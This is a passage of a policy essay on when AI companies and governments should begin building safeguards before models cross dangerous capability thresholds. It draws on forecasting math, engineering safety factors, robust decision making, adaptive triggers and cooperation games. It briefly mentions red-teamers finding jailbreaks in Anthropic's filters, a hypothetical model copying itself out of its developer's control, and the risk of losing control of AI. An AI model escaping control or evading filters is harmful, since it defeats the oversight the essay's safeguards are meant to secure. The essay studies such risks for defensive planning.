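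Signatories to the EU's code of practice already have to provide some of the numbers in this calculation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to estimate dates, which can be ranges or probability distributions, and to state their assumptions. They also have to describe the safeguards they would need at each level of risk. But the chapter's list of required contents doesn't include how long those safeguards take to build. Without that, a regulator can't tell whether a company with a reasonable forecast has already missed the date when it needed to start building.

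### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Crossing dates probably don't follow a bell curve. If the main uncertainty is how long a slowdown might last, their distribution has a long tail of late dates. A lognormal curve, which has such a tail, puts less probability on very early dates than a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. If the crossing date follows a lognormal curve, the planner should have started about three months ago instead of six, and starting today leaves a 15% chance of being late.

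The possibility that AI will speed up AI research has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a speed-up that brings the crossing to around month 4, give or take two months, and the other dates are late enough to keep the overall mean at 17 months and the standard deviation at 8. The start date moves to seven and a half months ago, and starting today leaves a 21% chance that the safeguards will be late. The planner's exact start date therefore depends on the estimate of the early tail, but it has already passed under all three shapes.

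The assumption that crossing date and build time are independent is also doubtful. AI tools that speed up research may help engineers build safeguards faster, so early crossings would tend to come with short build times. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the start date under the bell curve moves to three and a half months ago. Fast progress could instead lengthen build times by pulling engineers onto new products or forcing them to defend against stronger models than they had designed for. With a correlation of −0.5, the start date moves to about eight months ago. Nobody has enough completed cases to estimate this correlation, so the planner shouldn't count on it being positive.

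### When the buffer no longer fits

A late start doesn't make harm inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if the interval between major capability changes is shorter than the time needed to assess each one and respond, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a company may delay deployment until further controls are ready. The planner can use measures like these to make up for the missing six months.

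For the next threshold, the company can start work when a model reaches a test result well below the dangerous level, as Google does with its alert thresholds. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google also applies some safeguards before models reach its critical levels. The company can use the start-date formula to work out how low to set the trigger. Suppose the time from trigger to crossing has a standard deviation of 3 months, less than the forecast's 8 because models have less far to go. For a nine-month build and a 5% tolerance for being late, the trigger has to come 9 + 1.645 × √18, or 16 months, before the expected crossing. At one doubling every four and a quarter months, that is nearly four doublings below the threshold. A trigger only 12 months ahead would leave a 24% chance of being late.

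Companies can also build safeguards before any test shows a need for them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company did this. It had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February under ordinary protections because the model was far enough below its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. But the model had improved somewhat on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. It decided to use stronger protections for its next, most advanced model even if it hadn't yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic wanted to be prepared before the protections were required, and it expected to need practice in running and refining them.

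The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of these tests. Some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. In May, Anthropic released it with the stronger protections, although the company had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less and didn't get the stronger protections.

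Anthropic activated the new protections three months after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, but it had already been building them the previous October. A company that started from nothing in February would probably have been late. The early start also gave outside researchers time to attack the new filters while they were running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which didn't need them. Those attacks and other tests revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic found ways to fix.

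Anthropic kept the drawbacks of acting early fairly small. At first the filters covered only biological weapons, and vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic expected some wrongly blocked requests and a moderate increase in computing costs. The protections may have come too soon, and critics could cite Active Site's trial as evidence. But a company that accepts a 5% chance of being late should expect its safeguards to be early 19 times out of 20, so one early activation is not evidence of a bad policy.

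If a model crosses a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready, the company can limit who uses it in the meantime. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by a number that depends on how the company releases it. The number is 1 for public access through the company's own interface, less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and can be more than 1 for open weights.

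Suppose vetted access cuts the harm to a tenth but turns away business worth two idle months for every month it lasts. An unprotected month is then as bad as 1.9 + 2 = 3.9 idle months, instead of 19. The accepted chance of being late rises to 20%, so starting today, with a 17% chance of being late, becomes acceptable. The figure of a tenth is the weak point, since Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest on how well release conditions work. Access limits also help only if the company notices the crossing.

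The remaining substitute is slower development, and how a company slows down makes a large difference. A six-month pause that starts today delays every possible crossing date by six months and restores the 5% tolerance. Slowing the pace of progress also delays the expected crossing, but it widens the uncertainty around that date. To meet the tolerance this way, the company would have to develop at about 41% of its normal speed, which pushes the expected crossing past month 41. Both calculations consider only the company's own models, and a rival that keeps developing could cross at any time.

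Delay also does little good unless somebody uses the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its growing compute between customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period, 18 months at full speed, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below about 1%, and wants no milestone to come more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't catch up.

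Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If the company uses all its compute for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the work takes about 17 of the 30 available months. No plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. The actual threshold is higher, because the company also needs compute to develop the models.

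One plan puts all compute into safety research first and then repeats the original development path. Because compute quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. The plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, assuming the lowest productivity at which it is sure to keep both promises. Over five years, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received, including all of the value from the first two years.

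The 75% and 8% are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. They also concern loss of control, whereas the planner's threshold concerns biological weapons. Gan's more general point is that slowing down can add risk. The danger of operating a model grows with each month of use, while the danger of moving to a stronger one depends on how far capability advances. A slower path to the same capability therefore increases the first danger without reducing the second, unless safety research improves protection along the way. The planner's case is simpler, because the company knows what it would build during the delay and roughly how long the work would take.

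### What engineers add for unknown failures

Engineers faced the problem of unreliable probabilities long before AI developers did. Their usual answer is a *safety factor*, the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the maximum load they expect it to carry. A bridge with a factor of 2 should withstand twice that maximum. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, distinguishes this from a safety margin, such as the minimum distance between aircraft, which engineers add rather than multiply by. Both are safety reserves, which Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, count as one of four main kinds of protection, along with inherently safe design, systems that fail safely, and procedures.

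The planner's 14-month buffer is a probabilistic margin, because it comes from an estimated distribution and a chosen tolerance. Starting six months ago would have allowed 23 months for a nine-month job, so the buffer can also be expressed as a factor of about 2.6, but its purpose is not clear from the number alone.

According to Hansson, engineers use safety factors to allow for five sources of failure: higher loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. The first two resemble the planner's uncertain crossing date and build time. Engineers could in principle describe loads and material strengths with probability distributions, although they often have too little data to know the shape of the tails. The other three are mistakes in the calculation or the theory behind it, so the calculation can't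 easily allow for them.

Evidence from construction supports this concern. *System Reliability*, a chapter on calculating how likely structures are to fail, acknowledges that human errors, which its models leave out, cause most failures. The calculated probabilities are therefore much smaller than the failure rates engineers observe.

Hansson imagines an analyst showing that a ship is almost certain not to sink, and that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The builders of the *Titanic* trusted its watertight compartments and provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

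The planner's 5% chance of being late also assumes that the forecast contains no serious unnoticed mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it does contain one, and that safeguards started on schedule would then be late half the time. The true chance of being late is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%, almost twice the calculated figure.

This is a reason to supplement the probabilistic calculation, not to abandon it. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors cover dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) similarly treats safety-factor rules as methods for deciding with incomplete data. Following such a rule doesn't guarantee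 the right decision.

Some AI rules already require a comparable reserve. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, signatories of the European code must quantify a safety margin before releasing a model, allowing for gaps in their tests and for users who get round the safeguards. But AI developers lack much of what makes safety factors work for bridges.

Engineers can measure load and strength in the same units, but no common unit exists for a model's ability to help a weapon-maker and a filter's ability to block that help. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer was a kind of safety factor, but the company couldn't measure it reliably. Engineers have also had time to refine their safety factors and write them into standards since the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. AI developers have only a few known threshold crossings to learn from.

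A margin of capability also shrinks quickly. If models' time horizons double every four and a quarter months, a twofold margin disappears in that time, whereas a bridge's traffic may take decades to double. And people change their behaviour when they feel protected. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drive faster or brake later. Similarly, a company that trusts its safeguards may release stronger models sooner and use up its planned margin.

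For these reasons, doubling the build time would be a poor substitute for the start-date formula. It would mean the planner should have started one month ago, with a 15% chance of being late even if the forecast is sound. A better approach is to prepare safeguards that work whatever the cause of the emergency, as lifeboats do. For example, a company could prepare and rehearse a way to withdraw a model from all its customers within hours. This would work even if the crossing happened in a way that nobody on the panel had considered, though it would not recover a copy that somebody had already stolen.

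## Planning when no probability distribution can be trusted

The start-date formula requires the average, standard deviation and shape of the probability distribution for the crossing date. Suppose the planner asks the panel for these for a cyber threshold, and the panel splits into three groups. One thinks AI is already speeding up AI research and expects a crossing in month 6. Another extends the current trend and says month 18. The last expects a shortage of chips and says month 36. All three have heard each other's reasons, and none will change its forecast. The planner could weight the groups 20%, 50% and 30% and apply the formula, but nobody on the panel accepts those weights, and the start date would depend heavily on them.

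Policy analysts call this *deep uncertainty*. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) uses the term for situations in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. A very wide forecast range is not deeply uncertain in this sense if everyone who uses it accepts the probabilities.

AI forecasts often fail that test. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD has published scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to faster progress. The OECD assigned them no probabilities and judged that current evidence can't rule out any of them.

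The planner doesn't have to discard every probability. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) deals with economic models of climate change, whose structure experts dispute. The study averaged over ordinary uncertainty about the numbers inside each model, but kept 100 model structures separate instead of weighting them. Similarly, the planner could accept each group's range around its own date without deciding which group is right.

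### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* starts with the plans and looks for the futures in which each would fail, whereas the usual approach is to predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the method as a repeating cycle. The method grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the war, and the modellers declined. But a simulation that can't predict a war may still show that a particular fleet would do badly under many assumptions.

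An analysis goes through these steps:

1. List the goals, the possible strategies and the uncertainties, and build a model that gives the result of any strategy in any future.
2. Run every strategy through many futures, often thousands, chosen for their variety and not their likelihood.
3. Calculate each strategy's *regret* in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best listed strategy does in that same future.
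4. Search the results for a short description of the futures in which a strategy fails.
5. Revise the strategies, or invent new ones, and run them all again.

With only three futures, the planner can do this by hand. Suppose the cyber safeguard takes 12 months to build. The loss is 1 for each month the safeguard is ready before the crossing, and 10 for each month it is missing after the crossing.

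| Strategy | Cost if crossing is in month 6 | Month 18 | Month 36 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Start in month 6 | 120 | 0 | 18 | 60 |

Building now finishes the safeguard in month 12. If models cross the threshold in month 6, building now leaves six exposed months, at a cost of 60, while starting in month 6 leaves twelve. In the two later futures, starting in month 6 costs 6 less than building now. The largest regret is therefore 6 for building now and 60 for starting in month 6. A planner who follows the *minimax regret* rule chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is building now.

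This result uses no probabilities and barely depends on the costs. If an exposed month costs u instead of 10, the two largest regrets are 6 and 6u, so building now has the smaller maximum regret whenever an exposed month is worse than an idle one. The three groups also don't have to agree on when the crossing will happen. Those who expect it in month 18 or 36 think building now wastes 6, which they may be willing to accept. In a study of the Colorado River, parties with competing claims to the water used the method to agree on which shortages threatened them and how to respond.

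Step 4 is trivial here, since both strategies do worst when the crossing comes in month 6. With thousands of futures and varying build times, an algorithm might find that building now fails when the crossing comes before month 9 and the build takes more than 10 months. One remedy would be to limit the model to vetted users, which would cut the cost of an exposed month from 10 to 3 on the figures used earlier. Building now with this fallback costs 18, 6 and 24. Finding such a plan is usually more useful than ranking the original ones.

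In an early full-scale application of the method, Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should cut greenhouse gases with a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both, or neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they generated 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but differed up to tenfold in emissions by mid-century. The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two options. The tax alone did best when new technology spread easily and climate damage was small, and the combination did best otherwise. The combination's regret was fairly small even where it was not the best option. The researchers then used a search algorithm to look for futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

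### Adaptive pathways

Haasnoot and colleagues, in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), advise planners to commit to short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones, so a plan doesn't have to fix every start date today. Their approach builds on earlier work for the Dutch government, whose officials had to update plans based on old national climate scenarios when new ones came out in 2006.

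Dutch researchers avoided this problem by separating the condition under which a measure fails from the date when that condition arrives. Suppose a dike is high enough for one metre of sea-level rise. It will last a century if the sea rises one centimetre a year and fifty years if it rises two. A new climate scenario changes the date but not the one-metre limit, so most of the plan still holds.

To build a pathway, planners identify the conditions under which each action would fail and the actions that could replace it. They draw the result like a metro map, in which each line is an action that ends where it stops working, and the stations mark where planners can switch to another action. They use the map to choose what to do first, including inexpensive steps that keep later options open. They also choose *signposts*, the measurements to watch, and *triggers*, the values of those measurements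 at which they will start the next action.

The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood protection, helped develop the approach and adopted it. Planners of London's flood defences used similar ideas in the Thames Estuary 2100 study. Dutch planners have good reason to decide early because, according to ClimateChangePost, the dikes and storm-surge barriers begun after the country's last great flood disaster took about half a century to complete.

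Haasnoot and colleagues later found that watching for the harm itself, such as flooding, often gives signals that are too late or unreliable. Severe floods are so rare that a few decades of records reveal little about a trend. For AI, the worst trigger would be a catastrophic attack. Test scores and minor incidents are less directly connected to the harm, but they come earlier and are more frequent.

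For the planner's cyber threshold, filters on users' requests might be enough until a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. The signpost could be the share of hard hacking challenges that a model solves from start to finish. The trigger could be 30%, and the company would start building the stronger safeguard once a model passes it. The map would also show which actions rule out others. For example, if the company publishes the model's weights, it can no longer take any action that depends on controlling access to the model.

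### How much warning a trigger must give

The planner could also wait for a trigger and start the 12-month build on the day it goes off. The next table adds two versions of this plan, one with a trigger that goes off nine months before the crossing and one with a trigger that goes off twelve months before. If models cross in month 6, both triggers have already gone off, so the company starts today. The last two columns compare the fixed plans with each version separately, because regret depends on which alternatives are available.

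| Strategy | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 36 | Largest regret, 9-month trigger available | Largest regret, 12-month trigger available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| Start in month 6 | 120 | 0 | 18 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, 9 months' warning | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | – |
| Wait, 12 months' warning | 60 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

With nine months' warning, waiting makes the safeguard three months late in both later futures. Waiting is then no better than building now in any of the three futures, so no set of probabilities could justify it. With twelve months' warning, waiting is at least as good as building now in all three, whatever their probabilities.

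An adaptive plan therefore works only if the warning covers all or nearly all of the lead time. With these costs, waiting has the smaller maximum regret as long as the warning falls short by no more than 1.2 months. If an exposed month costs 19 instead of 10, that limit drops to about 19 days.

The planner should set the trigger earlier than calculated, because lateness causes much larger losses than idleness. With 15 months' warning, waiting leads to losses of 60, 3 and 3 in the three futures. A trigger three months too early therefore means a loss of 3 in each later future, compared with 30 for a trigger three months too late. Noise in test scores can easily shift a trigger by three months.

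Slow decisions also reduce warning time. Xavier suggests reviewing the rules every quarter or every six months. If a company checks its signposts only twice a year, an average of three months will pass before anyone acts on a trigger, which cuts twelve months' warning to nine. Monitoring a few important signposts continuously would avoid most of that delay.

A fallback can make up for short warning. If the company can switch to vetted access as soon as a model crosses the threshold, waiting with nine months' warning costs 18, 9 and 9 in the three scenarios. Building now costs 18, 6 and 24, and starting in month 6 costs 36, 0 and 18. The largest regret is then 9 for waiting, 15 for building now and 18 for starting in month 6. So if vetted access works as assumed, waiting has the smallest maximum regret, even though the safeguard will be late.

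Few existing triggers would give a full year's warning. OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cyber came seven months apart, so a 12-month build started at High would have finished five months late, a loss of 50 on the planner's scale.

### Triggers proposed for AI policy

Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are useful on any timeline, such as forums for international coordination, from policies that suit only some timelines. For example, strict near-term safety rules make sense only if progress is fast, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is slow.

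They also match each kind of policy to the evidence that should set it off:

| Policy | What should set it off | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it |
| Research and talent | Nothing; it should run continuously | Stopping and restarting is costly |
| Help for displaced workers | Observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Governments can measure these and adjust |

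The last row has the same warning problem as the planner's safeguard. Governments can see layoffs as they happen, but Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining capacity and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. Governments therefore have to set up both in advance and use the trigger only to decide when to activate them.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reassessing long timelines: AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The software trigger may be met soon. At the pace in METR's November figures, the best models would reach a two-week time horizon in the spring of 2027, although real projects may take longer. But this trigger would provide too little information, and provide it too late, for a government that needs two years to prepare.

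Laws and government rules are usually vaguer. Kolt and colleagues compared prominent AI governance frameworks and found that they provide for revision but don't specify what kind of information should prompt it. Without that specification, officials have to argue about whether the evidence is sufficient while also arguing about what to do.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, including ones that fall between existing categories, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps.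 For instance, two companies might both rely on the same cloud provider to shut something down, while the provider's plan doesn't include doing so.

The registry would give companies reasons to file serious plans. A good plan might qualify a company for lighter regulation or access to public computing, and the company could post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met. Nobody has tried this for AI, but nuclear safety and public health have parts of it, such as a common scale for classifying nuclear incidents and a duty on countries to report disease outbreaks within a set time. The registry is attractive partly because participants don't have to agree on when any threshold will be crossed, only on what they will do if it is.

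### Robustness tests for AI so far

Nobody appears to have published a full robust-decision study of when to build AI safeguards. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists simulation among the most underused tools in AI governance.

The nearest simulation is in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), which examines how much authority an organisation should give an AI system over its decisions. The paper compares an adaptive rule with simpler ones on the same simulated histories, in which the AI was reliable, improving, noisy or degraded. The adaptive rule reduced the AI's authority when its behaviour got worse and restored it when the evidence improved. This supports adjusting to signals in general, but the rule assigns probabilities to the AI's hidden condition, which deep uncertainty rules out. The simulation also has no crossing dates or build times.

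*AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, tested policies by judgment instead. Evaluators rated more than forty options for Europe across five futures: a plateau in AI progress, domination by a few companies, an arms race between the United States and China, international cooperation, and AI that automates its own development. They kept twenty that did well in all five, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

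This method is quick, and it covers political futures that are hard to model. But evaluators who like a policy can probably think of a reason why it helps in every scenario, and a simulation would at least require them to express that reason as a number. CFG warns that its measures work as a system and that carrying out only some of them may fail. If a policy is robust only when nineteen others also pass, its individual score greatly overstates its robustness.

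In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares four futures in which AI brings large benefits but which differ in how much harm accidents and misuse cause. Jackson argues that being able to withstand and recover from AI incidents helps in all four, and matters more as the incidents get worse. For example, a hospital can prepare to keep working when its software fails without predicting when AI will cross a cyber threshold. Because all four futures assume large benefits, the comparison can't show whether resilience would still be worth its cost if AI brought little benefit.

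### What the answer leaves out

Whoever chooses the futures has a lot of influence over the result, and one group on the panel could change the decision by insisting on its favourite scenario. If the planner drops the crossing in month 6 as far-fetched, starting in month 6 costs 0 and 18 in the two remaining futures, while building now costs 6 and 24, so the later start is better. If the planner instead keeps all three futures and adds a crossing in month 120, building now leaves the safeguard idle for nine years. The largest regret from building now rises to 78, and waiting with nine months' warning becomes the best strategy, with a largest regret of 30.

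Running thousands of futures reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since somebody still chooses the limits of each input. Robalino and Lempert's search for counterexamples covered only futures that their model could produce. Regret also depends on which strategies are compared. The largest regret for building now rose from 6 to 24 when the 12-month trigger became available, although the costs of building now hadn't changed.

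Many statisticians would object more strongly that minimax regret ignores likelihood. Under this rule, the planner should build now even if a crossing in month 6 has one chance in a million. Compared with building now, starting in month 6 loses 6 less in the later futures and 60 more in the early one, so its expected loss is lower whenever the chance of an early crossing is below one in eleven.

I think this objection is right about minimax regret as an automatic rule, but weaker against robust decision making as analysts use it. They often bring probabilities back at the end by calculating how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. The panel that couldn't agree on a distribution may well agree on whether the chance of a crossing in month 6 is above or below one in eleven, which is a much easier question. If the panel splits on that question too, the planner at least knows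 which disagreement matters to the decision. Robalino and Lempert presented their results this way, in a chart showing which beliefs favour the tax alone and which favour the combination.

A trigger also has to stay in force until somebody acts on it. Robalino and Lempert assumed that future legislatures would follow the rules for raising the tax and ending the subsidy, and did not examine how to bind them. Mengesha expects companies to resist precise triggers because vague ones leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. False alarms also create pressure to relax a trigger. Some company proposals include exceptions from the start. Mengesha notes that Anthropic would allow weaker safeguards if another developer had already passed the threshold without them. If a company spends three months arguing over a trigger that gave exactly twelve months' warning, the cost returns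 to 30.

Xavier wants some controls to take effect automatically, partly to avoid such delays. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers. They argue that AI has already passed many milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, without any single one changing policy much, and that people can't foresee the context in which a trigger is met. They would instead use indicators to structure a continuing assessment.

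A company can partly satisfy both sides by letting the trigger automatically release the money and staff to build the safeguard, while executives decide later whether to switch it on.

### Cooperation under an uncertain threshold

Several companies may need to hold back together, and uncertainty about where the danger lies makes that harder. Mengesha cites experiments, modeled on climate negotiations, in which a group of players avoids a disaster only if they contribute enough in total. When the players didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

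In an invented example, five companies can each pay towards shared safety measures, and each loses 60 if a disaster happens. If everyone knows that a total of 100 prevents the disaster, each can pay 20. A company that withdraws saves 20 but loses 60, because the total falls to 80 and the disaster happens. Each company therefore has reason to pay as long as the others do.

Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from 50 to 150, with equal probability. The companies would do best by paying 30 each, which prevents the disaster for certain. But a company that withdraws saves 30 and raises the chance of disaster from zero to only 30%. Since the disaster would cost it 60, its expected loss is 18, and it gains 12 by withdrawing. Each of the others has the same incentive, and if they all withdraw, the disaster is certain and each loses 60.

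AI companies resemble the players who faced an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be before it causes a catastrophe. But cooperation could be easier for companies, because they deal with one another for years, governments can punish them, and customers may leave a company that behaves recklessly. Mengesha adds that doubt about what others will do also weakens cooperation, and a registry could reduce that doubt even if nobody learns where the danger begins.

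Publicity alone wouldn't be enough in the example, because a company gains by withdrawing even when it knows the other four will pay. A bond of more than 12, which a company forfeits if it pays less than its share, would remove the gain. For AI, the companies would have to tie the bond to something outsiders can check, such as starting a safeguard within a month of a published test result. The test result might be a poor guide to the danger, but outsiders would still know whether a company had kept its promise.
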